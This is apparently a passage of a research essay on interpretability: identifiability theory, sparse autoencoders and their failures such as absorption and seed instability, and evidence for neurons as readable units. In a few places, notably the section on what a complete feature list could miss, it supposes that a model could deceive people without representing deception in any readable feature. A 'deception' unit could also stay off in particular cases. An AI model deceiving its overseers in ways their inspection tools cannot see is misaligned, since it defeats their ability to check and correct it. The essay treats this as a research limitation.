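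Few researchers say what they are assuming when they move from a successful test to a claim about the mechanism. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions needed for identification. A second audit, of 30 papers, had the same result. Lin and Liu want authors to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false.

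### Assumptions that make recovery possible

Researchers in other fields have proved when hidden variables can be recovered uniquely. Independent component analysis separates mixed signals into their hidden sources, such as two people's voices recorded by two microphones that each pick up both. If the mixing is linear and invertible, the sources are statistically independent, and at most one has a normal distribution, the recordings determine the sources up to order and scale.

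Suppose the sources *s*₁ and *s*₂ are each +1 or −1, set by separate coin tosses. A rival description uses *u* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ and *v* = *s*₁ − *s*₂. When *u* is 2, *v* must be 0, and when *u* is 0, *v* must be 2 or −2. The possible values of *v* therefore depend on *u*, so we can reject the rival pair for not being independent. In Spirtes's particle example, there was no such reason to prefer one pair of variables to the other. Independence also can't rule out the rival pair if the sources are independent and normal with equal variance, because their sum and difference are then independent too.

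Independence is not enough to identify the variables if the mixing can be non-linear. For example, suppose a round cloud of points has two independent, normally distributed coordinates. If we rotate each point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, the cloud keeps the same distribution and the new coordinates are still independent, but each is a mixture of the old ones. Joshi and colleagues cite general proofs that unsupervised recovery is impossible without further structure. A result that holds for linear maps fails here when any invertible map is allowed, as it does for alignment maps.

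Researchers in causal representation learning look for that further structure. They assume that hidden variables produce the data through an unknown function, and study when those variables can be recovered. Recovery usually requires data in which interventions have changed the variables in different ways. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown set of concepts. Under its assumptions, the method recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale, but it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

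Even if a method recovers the variables that produced a text, such as its topic and its author's mood, a language model may use different variables to process that text. Applying a theorem about such recovery to the model therefore also requires evidence that the model computes the recovered variables.

### Whole blocks keep their meaning

Some methods, including DAS, recover groups of coordinates but leave the coordinates inside each group undetermined. If DAS finds a three-dimensional subspace for a variable, rotating the axes within that subspace doesn't change the result of any swap, so DAS gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another.

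In October 2026, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, proved which re-descriptions are safe in this situation. Divide a representation into blocks, let each block hold one high-level variable, and allow interventions that set whole blocks. An invertible re-description *T* is guaranteed to preserve every constructive abstraction built on those blocks if and only if it has the form

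*T* = σ ∘ *D*

Here *D* transforms each block separately, in any invertible way, and σ only reorders coordinates. Each block keeps its causal meaning as long as researchers track where σ moves it, but a single coordinate inside a block need not have one.

A two-variable example shows what goes wrong when a map mixes blocks. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be binary variables, each in its own block. Define *Y*₁ as the XOR of *X*₁ and *X*₂, and let *Y*₂ equal *X*₂. The original values can always be recovered, since *X*₁ is the XOR of *Y*₁ and *Y*₂. Now set *X*₁ to 0:

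| (*X*₁, *X*₂) before | (*X*₁, *X*₂) after | (*Y*₁, *Y*₂) before | (*Y*₁, *Y*₂) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The intervention sets one variable to a constant in the original coordinates, but in the new ones it copies *Y*₂ into *Y*₁, so *Y*₁ becomes 0 or 1 depending on the case. The two original variables also no longer have separate locations, because *X*₁ depends on both *Y*₁ and *Y*₂, and *X*₂ depends on *Y*₂. Translating the interventions as well preserves all the causal predictions, but not the constructive abstraction. The rival equality circuit had the same defect, since B2 could only be read from D1 and D2 together.

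The theorem covers only what is guaranteed for every abstraction, so a particular abstraction can still hold under a map that mixes blocks. Suppose there are two blocks of binary variables, (*X*₁, *X*₂) and (*X*₃, *X*₄), and each high-level variable is the XOR of its block. Replacing *X*₁ and *X*₂ with their XORs with *X*₃ mixes the blocks. But *X*₃ then appears twice in the XOR of the first block and cancels, so both high-level variables keep their values and locations.

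This removes one worry about uniqueness, because researchers who intervene on a whole subspace need not find the "true" axes inside it. It does not show that a network has only one set of blocks. Zaghw and colleagues assume that the blocks and the high-level model are already known and that the abstraction is exact. In a small experiment with artificial data, they transferred edits of whole blocks between separately trained autoencoders with little error, but they used only the four of ten additional autoencoders that reconstructed the data well.

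### Discovering variables without proposing them

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, June 2026) asks when researchers can learn the high-level model without first proposing an algorithm. It assumes that the low-level variables influence each other only through a smaller number of factors. For example, neurons 1 and 2 might both influence neurons 3 and 4, but only through one quantity, *Z*. In the causal graph, two arrows into *Z* and two out of it then replace the four arrows between neurons.

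In general, let *A* be a table with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if neuron *i* influences neuron *j*. The low-rank assumption is

*A* = *Q* ⋄ *R*ᵀ

*Q* records which neurons feed each factor, and *R* records which neurons each factor feeds. The symbol ⋄ stands for matrix multiplication with "or" in place of addition, so *A* has a 1 for every pair of neurons that at least one factor connects. Saulus and colleagues prove that the factors then form a causal abstraction of the neurons. A neuron can contribute to several factors, which constructive abstraction does not permit.

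The same arrows could still be compatible with different factors. For instance, splitting *Z* into two factors with the same connections would not change any arrow between neurons. To exclude such cases, the paper assumes that every factor has "anchors", meaning at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one that receives input only from it. The table *A* then determines the factors and their connections, apart from the order in which they are listed.

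This determines the connections but not the values, because any invertible relabelling of a factor's values gives the same behaviour if the rules that compute and use the factor are adjusted to match. When each factor is a weighted sum of the neurons that feed it, plus a constant, only its scale and zero point remain undetermined.

Saulus and colleagues based a training method on these results and tested it on artificial systems with known factors. When theory predicted recovery up to scale and zero point, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Results varied considerably between systems.

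They also tested five small networks trained to classify whether a number is divisible by 6, and set the method to find three factors. On a measure of dependence that runs from 0 to 1, the factors scored 0.72 on average for the expected concepts and 0.07 for irrelevant ones such as divisibility by 5, which is a useful comparison because it is as easy to read from the last digit as divisibility by 2. But while one factor had a correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, the dependence score for divisibility by 3 was only 0.32. The method may have missed that variable, or the networks may solve the task another way. The researchers have not yet tested whether changing the learned factors changes the networks' answers as expected.

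### What remains unverified for language models

Researchers do not know whether large language models satisfy the assumptions behind these theorems. Text may not vary in the ways causal representation learning requires. Topic, tone and style tend to change together, and researchers have no list of the hidden variables to use in designing cases that separate them.

The method of Saulus and colleagues needs the right number of factors, which nobody knows for a language model. Its proof that data determine the arrows also assumes that influences do not hide one another by canceling out. This assumption is risky for a neural network because each activation is an exact function of earlier ones. In a dense layer, almost every neuron has some influence on every neuron in the next layer, so the pattern of arrows may depend on which weak influences researchers ignore.

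Anchors may be the hardest condition to meet if the low-level variables are neurons. Saulus and colleagues consider it plausible that some neurons in a large network contribute to only one concept. But if superposition is widespread, many concepts may lack such a neuron, and the uniqueness proof would not apply. Anchors might still exist in a better set of low-level variables, such as learned features, but the result would then depend on how researchers chose those features.

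## Whether learned features are the basic units

Learned features would be a good set of low-level variables if every reasonable way of learning them led to the same ones. The most ambitious version of this hope, the strong feature hypothesis, combines four claims:

1. Every activation vector is a sum of features, each a fixed direction multiplied by a strength.
2. Each feature stands for one property that does not break down further.
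3. The list of features is finite, and nothing the network represents is missing from it.
4. A good enough method will find the list.

Few researchers have defended all four claims together. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) took no position on whether networks are fundamentally made of features, but they conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would yield "some idealized set of features", which is close to the last two claims. Peng and colleagues postulate the first claim and test what follows from it. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a canonical list of features exists. But a plan to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one for danger needs all four claims to be true.

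### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. Given an activation vector *x*, the encoder computes one number for each unit in the dictionary, and the decoder uses these numbers to rebuild the vector:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that one unit contributes, usually with its length fixed at one. In the original design, training minimises

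L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages having many active units. The number λ sets the balance between them. The newer TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries of f.

Researchers also choose the dictionary size. Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 units on GPT-2. The average squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the dictionaries grew, while the number of active units per token stayed between 35 and 44. The loss doesn't depend on what the network does with the activations afterwards, so a sparse autoencoder can describe them well with directions that the network never uses as variables.

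The penalty also explains the preference for combined units such as "blue square" in the first section. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, each present at strength 1, using two separate units incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single unit pointing halfway between them rebuilds the vector equally well with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

### The one-layer transformer

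Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 units. One unit responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit was active. Setting the unit to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and no single neuron behaved similarly. A rater scored how well units and neurons could be explained, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for units and 0 for neurons, where a score above 8 meant quite interpretable.

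When the SAE's output replaced the MLP activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 units, kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading these figures as the share of the layer that the features explained, because explaining the rest might require a very long list of rarer features.

They also found that features split as dictionaries grow. With 512 units, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 units, three did. One responded mostly to letters, one mostly to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Distinguishing letters from digits helps the model predict the next token. Its tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a single digit probably isn't a digit.

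Feature splitting is compatible with the strong hypothesis if the small dictionary only approximates the real features and the large one lists them. But we would also expect splitting if concepts could be divided indefinitely.

### Testing completeness and atomicity

Leask and colleagues tested completeness with SAE stitching, which moves units from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. They matched each unit in the larger dictionary to the unit in the smaller one with the most similar direction, measured by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). In GPT-2, adding units with a similarity below 0.7 usually reduced the reconstruction error. Adding units above 0.7 usually increased it, because they duplicated information already in the smaller dictionary. These units had to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead.

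Of the 1,536 units in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a smaller dictionary of 768. One of these units responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%. Leask and colleagues could move step by step from 768 units to 12,288 by alternately adding new units and swapping similar ones, and reconstruction improved on average at each stage.

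Stitching can't show that no complete dictionary exists, since a larger one might always be the complete one.

To test whether the units were atomic, they trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's units. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 directions in a large GPT-2 dictionary. Besides the parts named in the first section, the direction for Einstein contained units for space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The direction for "rugby" contained units for sports, words starting with R, and Ireland. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original unit from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

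These results are strong evidence that not every unit in a large dictionary is atomic, but weaker evidence about which parts are the real ones. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of "Einstein" was left over. Directions can also share a component because the network processes what they represent in similar ways, and the network may not compute that component first as a separate variable. Researchers would need to intervene on the parts to distinguish these possibilities.

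### Absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a related fault that is harder to notice. In an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B, one unit seemed to detect tokens that start with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", even though the model could spell that word and a linear probe on the same activations detected its first letter.

A second unit, specific to the word "short", represented the first letter instead. Its direction contained a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main unit's, but the second unit was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting the second unit to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of the word. That effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the unit before setting it to zero.

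This happens because the sparsity penalty favors activating fewer units. Every occurrence of "short" also starts with S, so an SAE can represent both facts with one unit and leave the general "starts with S" unit off. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features in perpendicular directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when the second occurred only with the first, it learned one unit for the first without the second and another for both together.

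They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries, so training a larger dictionary is not a general remedy. In the artificial case, the true features were linear, sparse and few, so the first three claims of the strong hypothesis held and only the fourth failed. The danger for a safety team is that a "deception" unit may look reliable on most examples but stay off in a specific situation that has its own unit.

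### Different seeds, different features

If SAEs recover a unique list of features, two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 units trained this way on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. They concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

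Later work found that the instability is concentrated in certain features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. They counted a feature as stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a close match, and unstable if at most 5% did. The type of SAE made a large difference:

| Type of SAE | Active units per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
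|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each unit | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

More training reduced the share of unstable features in the TopK dictionaries, but the share levelled off at about 8%. Allowing more active units increased it. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which about 64% of features were stable with 64 active units, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256.

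Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, against 11% for stable ones. Barez and colleagues likewise note that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, and recommend reporting stability alongside reconstruction error. Rare features can still be necessary for a safety team's work, however.

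Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs occupied much the same subspace, as if the runs had used different axes for the same region. To show that this can happen, they generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to one plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2 the shared region was much less compact, with an effective dimension about 60% of that of the whole space, so the synthetic example shows a possible mechanism but doesn't prove that it explains every unstable feature.

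### Features with several dimensions

Perhaps such a region has no stable axes for an SAE to find because the region itself is the real unit. Days of the week are the standard example. If Monday is at angle 0 on a circle of radius one and each following day is about 51 degrees further round, two coordinates locate every day. An SAE with one unit for each axis would represent Tuesday with activations of 0.62 and 0.78, for a penalty of 1.40λ, while a dedicated Tuesday unit would have a penalty of only λ. The penalty therefore favours seven separate units, none of which shows that the days form a cycle.

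Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found such shapes in Llama-3.1-8B for days, colours, ages and temperatures, among others. They call the shapes manifolds, meaning curved lines or surfaces with few dimensions. Moving the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's answers smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the shape.

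Five types of SAE all broke these shapes up, and no small group of units covered a whole shape. For the shape representing years, most of the SAEs learned some units that tracked the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that tracked the decade. Bhalla and colleagues argue that we should expect different seeds to give different features because a circle can be tiled in many equally good ways. On this view, the first claim of the strong hypothesis needs only a small change, so that an activation vector is a sum of points on a few shapes instead of a sum of directions.

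*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method called the block-sparse featurizer. The method groups directions into blocks, keeps the few blocks with the largest total contribution, and allows any position within a block. It does not treat the axes inside a block as special, which is consistent with the earlier result that whole blocks can keep their causal meaning when single coordinates do not. On artificial data made of known shapes, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with 53% for an ordinary SAE.

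For the vision model DINOv3, the blocks also gave shorter descriptions. Specifying which 4 of 100 blocks are active takes about 22 bits, compared with about 70 for specifying which 12 of 300 separate directions are active. Describing the position inside each block takes additional bits, but the total was lowest with two to four dimensions per block. Even when Fel and colleagues allowed sixteen dimensions, the average block used about three. In the older vision model InceptionV1, one block covered curves of every orientation, which earlier work had divided among many neurons or SAE units.

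However, blocks do not remove the problem of choosing units. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained ten of these models on artificial data with 128 known features. Some features still split across two blocks, and which features split varied with the seed, although every feature fitted into a single block in at least one run. Making blocks with overlapping directions compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. When they trained blocks on real vision models, most features were again spread over several blocks. Fixed-size blocks can also merge features, and up to three one-dimensional features sometimes ended up in one block.

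### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues offer the best recent defence of a fundamental list of features. Besides the uniqueness theorem in the first section, they prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the features should still recover the most common ones, if its sparsity is set appropriately and the features don't always occur together. A larger dictionary should keep these and add rarer ones. The theory therefore predicts the gaps that Leask and colleagues found in small dictionaries.

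Peng and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 units had matches in dictionaries of all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 units. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. The directions found by principal component analysis, a standard method that looks for the greatest variation, usually had no overlap between collections, and the overlap never exceeded 15%. Some general features disappeared as dictionaries grew, as in feature splitting, but returned in still larger ones alongside their more specific versions.

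This is good evidence that SAEs find something more stable than an arbitrary set of axes. It doesn't establish that the stable features are atomic, because a "Wednesday" unit could reappear in every dictionary even if the network's own variable were the whole circle of days. The matches also cover only the features' directions and when they are active, not the effects of changing them.

### What a complete list could leave out

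Critics of the strong hypothesis also question whether the world divides into simple concepts, an objection that would apply even to a perfect SAE. "Dog" might be one concept or a combination of all the breeds, and "greyhound" might be simpler or more complex than "dog". A big enough dictionary could have a separate unit for every piece of training data. It would reconstruct everything without explaining any of it, much as giving every number an unrelated name would be useless for arithmetic.

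Some variables may also have no meaning in terms of the input. A program that repeats a step five times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the text being processed. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most, which would make a counter look meaningless. This method can also mislead them about ordinary features. In one circuit, a unit might encode whether a noun is singular or plural, even though the passages that activate it most suggest something much narrower.

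The most serious objection for safety is that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't represent anywhere. A chess program might choose a move because it searched thousands of continuations. It has a variable for the chosen move, but perhaps none for the reason. A bacterium behaves as if its goal were to reproduce, but it doesn't represent that goal. A model could therefore deceive people without a deception feature, and a complete list of its features would not reveal this. Language models probably don't contain a literal chess-style search, but the example shows that the third claim needs its own evidence.

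Features are still useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour, because that requires only some important variables to have readable directions, and many do. The four claims matter when someone wants to conclude that a list of features is complete. I find the objections convincing against that conclusion, but much less convincing against using features to form hypotheses and then testing them by intervention.

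### From features to causal accounts

An SAE describes activations at one place in a network, so it can't explain how some features produce others. A transcoder is a variant that takes an MLP block's input and predicts the block's output through a few active units. Each unit therefore has both a condition that activates it and a direction in which it pushes the output. Researchers have used transcoders to simplify circuit analysis. Leask and colleagues mention one example, the analysis of GPT-2's ability to choose a number greater than a given one.

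Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers developed further in 2025, describe how learned features contribute to one response. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the MLP blocks with transcoders, and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they took on that prompt. The total input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the transcoders' reconstruction errors. The graph shows the larger contributions as arrows.

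Transcoders are imperfect, so for each block the researcher adds back an error, the difference between the block's real output and the transcoder's prediction. Adding the errors makes the substitute model reproduce the original's answer exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. Suppose a unit that promotes the answer "Austin" receives 5 from a "Texas" unit, 3 from a "capital city" unit and 4 from errors. A third of its input is then unexplained, because errors have arrows leading out of them but none leading in.

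Errors also limit what the graph can predict. If someone switches off the "Texas" unit, the graph keeps each error at its old value, but the blocks in the real model would respond to the change, and their errors could change too. Researchers therefore have to repeat the intervention in the original model. The graph also holds attention fixed, so it can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that token.

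The choice of units can affect the graph even where the errors are small. If a transcoder has absorbed "starts with S" into a unit for "short", the graph for spelling "short" will run through that unit, while the graph for another word may run through the general "starts with S" unit. The two graphs would suggest different mechanisms even if the model spells both words in the same way.

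## Whether neurons or weight components are the basic units

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are separate networks trained to imitate part of the original network, so their units may not match anything the original uses. To avoid this risk, researchers can go back to studying the neurons in the MLP blocks or split the network's own weights into simpler pieces.

### Why neurons might be special

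The case for neurons is that the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive 1 and −1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the layer outputs (1, 0). If ReLU were applied to the pair's coordinates along the two diagonals instead, it would change nothing, because those coordinates are 0 and about 1.41. The layer would then output (1, −1). Rotating the axes therefore changes what the layer computes. The only linear changes of coordinates that preserve the computation are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number.

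This is a strong reason to treat neurons as native, but only in layers that have such a function. The hidden layer of the rotated AND network had none, so there was no more reason to treat its neurons as native than to treat the coordinates before the rotation that way. The argument also doesn't show that each neuron holds a whole variable. In the hand-built equality network, h1 and h2 are each easy to describe, but neither holds B1 on its own.

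Many recent language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use neurons with a gate. The activation of such a neuron is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the vector that the neuron receives, and g and u are its weights. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, close to zero for very negative numbers and close to the number itself for large positive ones. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed output vector. If g · x is 4 and u · x is −3, the gate is open and a is about −11.8. If g · x is −4 instead, the gate is almost closed and a is only about 0.2. A gated neuron can be strongly active with either sign, and researchers often study the two signs, or "poles", separately.

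### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the 2014 image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues described a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An automated project at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

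*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two further reasons why researchers moved to other units. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, also seemed to be spread over many neurons. Most researchers accepted superposition, which would explain much of this.

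### Rereading the early evidence

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped produce some of that evidence at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Cammarata presents the essay's thesis as a working hypothesis.

Its main example is InceptionV1. When researchers first studied the network, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but retrained the network with architectural changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, retraining without adding neurons should not have fixed the problem.

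Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, rather than responding to more unrelated things as we would expect from superposition. One neuron might respond to many kinds of cars, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. This is good evidence about image networks of this design, but it is less certain to apply to language models, which have to represent far more than a network that sorts images into a fixed list of categories.

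The essay also reinterprets a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, which became the standard illustration of superposition. The network seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published example. The neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape that both contain, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage of the essay.

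On this account, a neuron's seemingly arbitrary mixture of functions is usually the result of gradual growth. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

A list of interpretable neurons can miss some of a network's features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers, where researchers had already identified neurons that detect curves at various angles. The autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set and were not apparent in any single neuron. They also split some polysemantic neurons into more specific parts.

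### How clean is a language model?

Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. About 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Results were similar for models with up to trillions of parameters.

These percentages depend on several choices. Including weaker activations adds related topics. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The auditor has to decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. The unit of counting matters too, because a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative would count as two clean poles. The tool can also make mistakes. It used only the text before each token, so it listed some of the Titanic neuron's activity as unrelated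 when the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". Cammarata advises against relying heavily on any single score.

Researchers at the AI lab Transluce had already found neurons useful for tracing circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) showed that explanations using MLP neurons can be as sparse as those using SAE units. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. When a model had to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital, small groups of neurons encoded the intermediate steps.

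### Testing the descriptions

A month after the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested three ways the case for neurons could have failed. Single neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, their strong activations might have too many causes for a short description, or no description might be precise enough to predict those activations. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts.

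Silencing the weakest 92.2% of expert activations for each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so most of the neurons' influence came from their strongest activations.

Next they traced which earlier neurons caused a given neuron's activation and which later neurons it affected, then clustered these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron's main mode was for Colorado, but it also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping activations by what the network does with them is closer to a causal definition of a variable than grouping passages by topic.

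Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict from the description whether a passage activates the neuron | Random text | 95% accuracy |
| Replace the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description | Silencing the neuron | 73% of the restorable damage repaired |
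| Write text that activates the neuron | The strongest activation in 10 billion tokens of text | Even stronger activations |

The 73% is a share of the most that any simulation could have restored in this test. If silencing a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and a perfect simulation could undo 8 of them, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 5.8 units.

The simulation is the most informative of the three because it uses the description inside the model. Detection is easier, since even a vague description such as "boats" separates most relevant passages from random text. The simulation and the study of modes both focus on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

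A reply from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, questioned how far the sparsity result extends. The 92.2% leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. With its neurons included, the best ranking still had to keep 12% of active neurons to stay within the same 2.9% limit. The reply then applied that limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more of them:

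| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These counts are consistent with the circuits of about a hundred neurons, because those circuits explain one narrow behaviour, whereas the limit here covers everything that affects the prediction of a token. But even if each neuron is readable, nobody can follow 286,000 descriptions to understand why a model predicted one word, so researchers would still have to group neurons into larger variables.

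### What a neuron adds

Most earlier work described neurons by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output. They did this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced the lens to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

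The J-lens estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final residual stream vector. The effect differs between texts, so researchers average it over many texts and positions to get a matrix J. For a neuron with output vector w, J w is the neuron's typical effect on the final vector. Multiplying J w by the model's unembedding matrix, which turns a final vector into a score for each token, shows which tokens the neuron promotes.

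Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions. In the final layer, the first raises the score of "John" and the second raises the score of "Mary". A neuron in an early layer adds (0, 2), which would promote "Mary" if it reached the final layer unchanged. But if later layers typically turn a change of (0, 1) into (1, 0), the final effect is (2, 0), and the neuron promotes "John".

With this method, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two different contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. The neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it adds the same concept in both contexts. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

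This finding resolves part of the original worry, but it doesn't make the neuron a variable for either topic. Silencing it to remove knowledge of the password cracker would also affect answers to questions about the Gospel.

Shone and Dunlap tested the second objection to neurons by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons in different layers seem to write in approximately the same coordinates. To test the third objection, they switched off neurons involved in recalling facts. They usually had to switch off many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented related concepts, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable. This fits Yavuz's finding that entirely different sets of neurons could each change an answer.

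The J-lens is an average, so a neuron's effect in one context may differ from its typical effect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy measurements. They reduced the problem by fitting a separate matrix to each cluster of activations and mostly discarding the clusters with poor readouts. Because the lens expresses everything in tokens, it may also miss variables that don't correspond to any word, such as the counter in the previous section.

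*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared neurons with trained tools. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This suggests that neurons are usable causal variables, but it does not show that they are the only ones.

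### What readable neurons leave out

Some researchers doubt that readable neurons would make networks much easier to understand. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model. Later measurements by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap partly address Potts's complaint, but they do little to address Hilton's, because describing a part is different from knowing the algorithm it belongs to. For example, someone could correctly describe every neuron of the equality network without noticing that the network compares the results of two comparisons.

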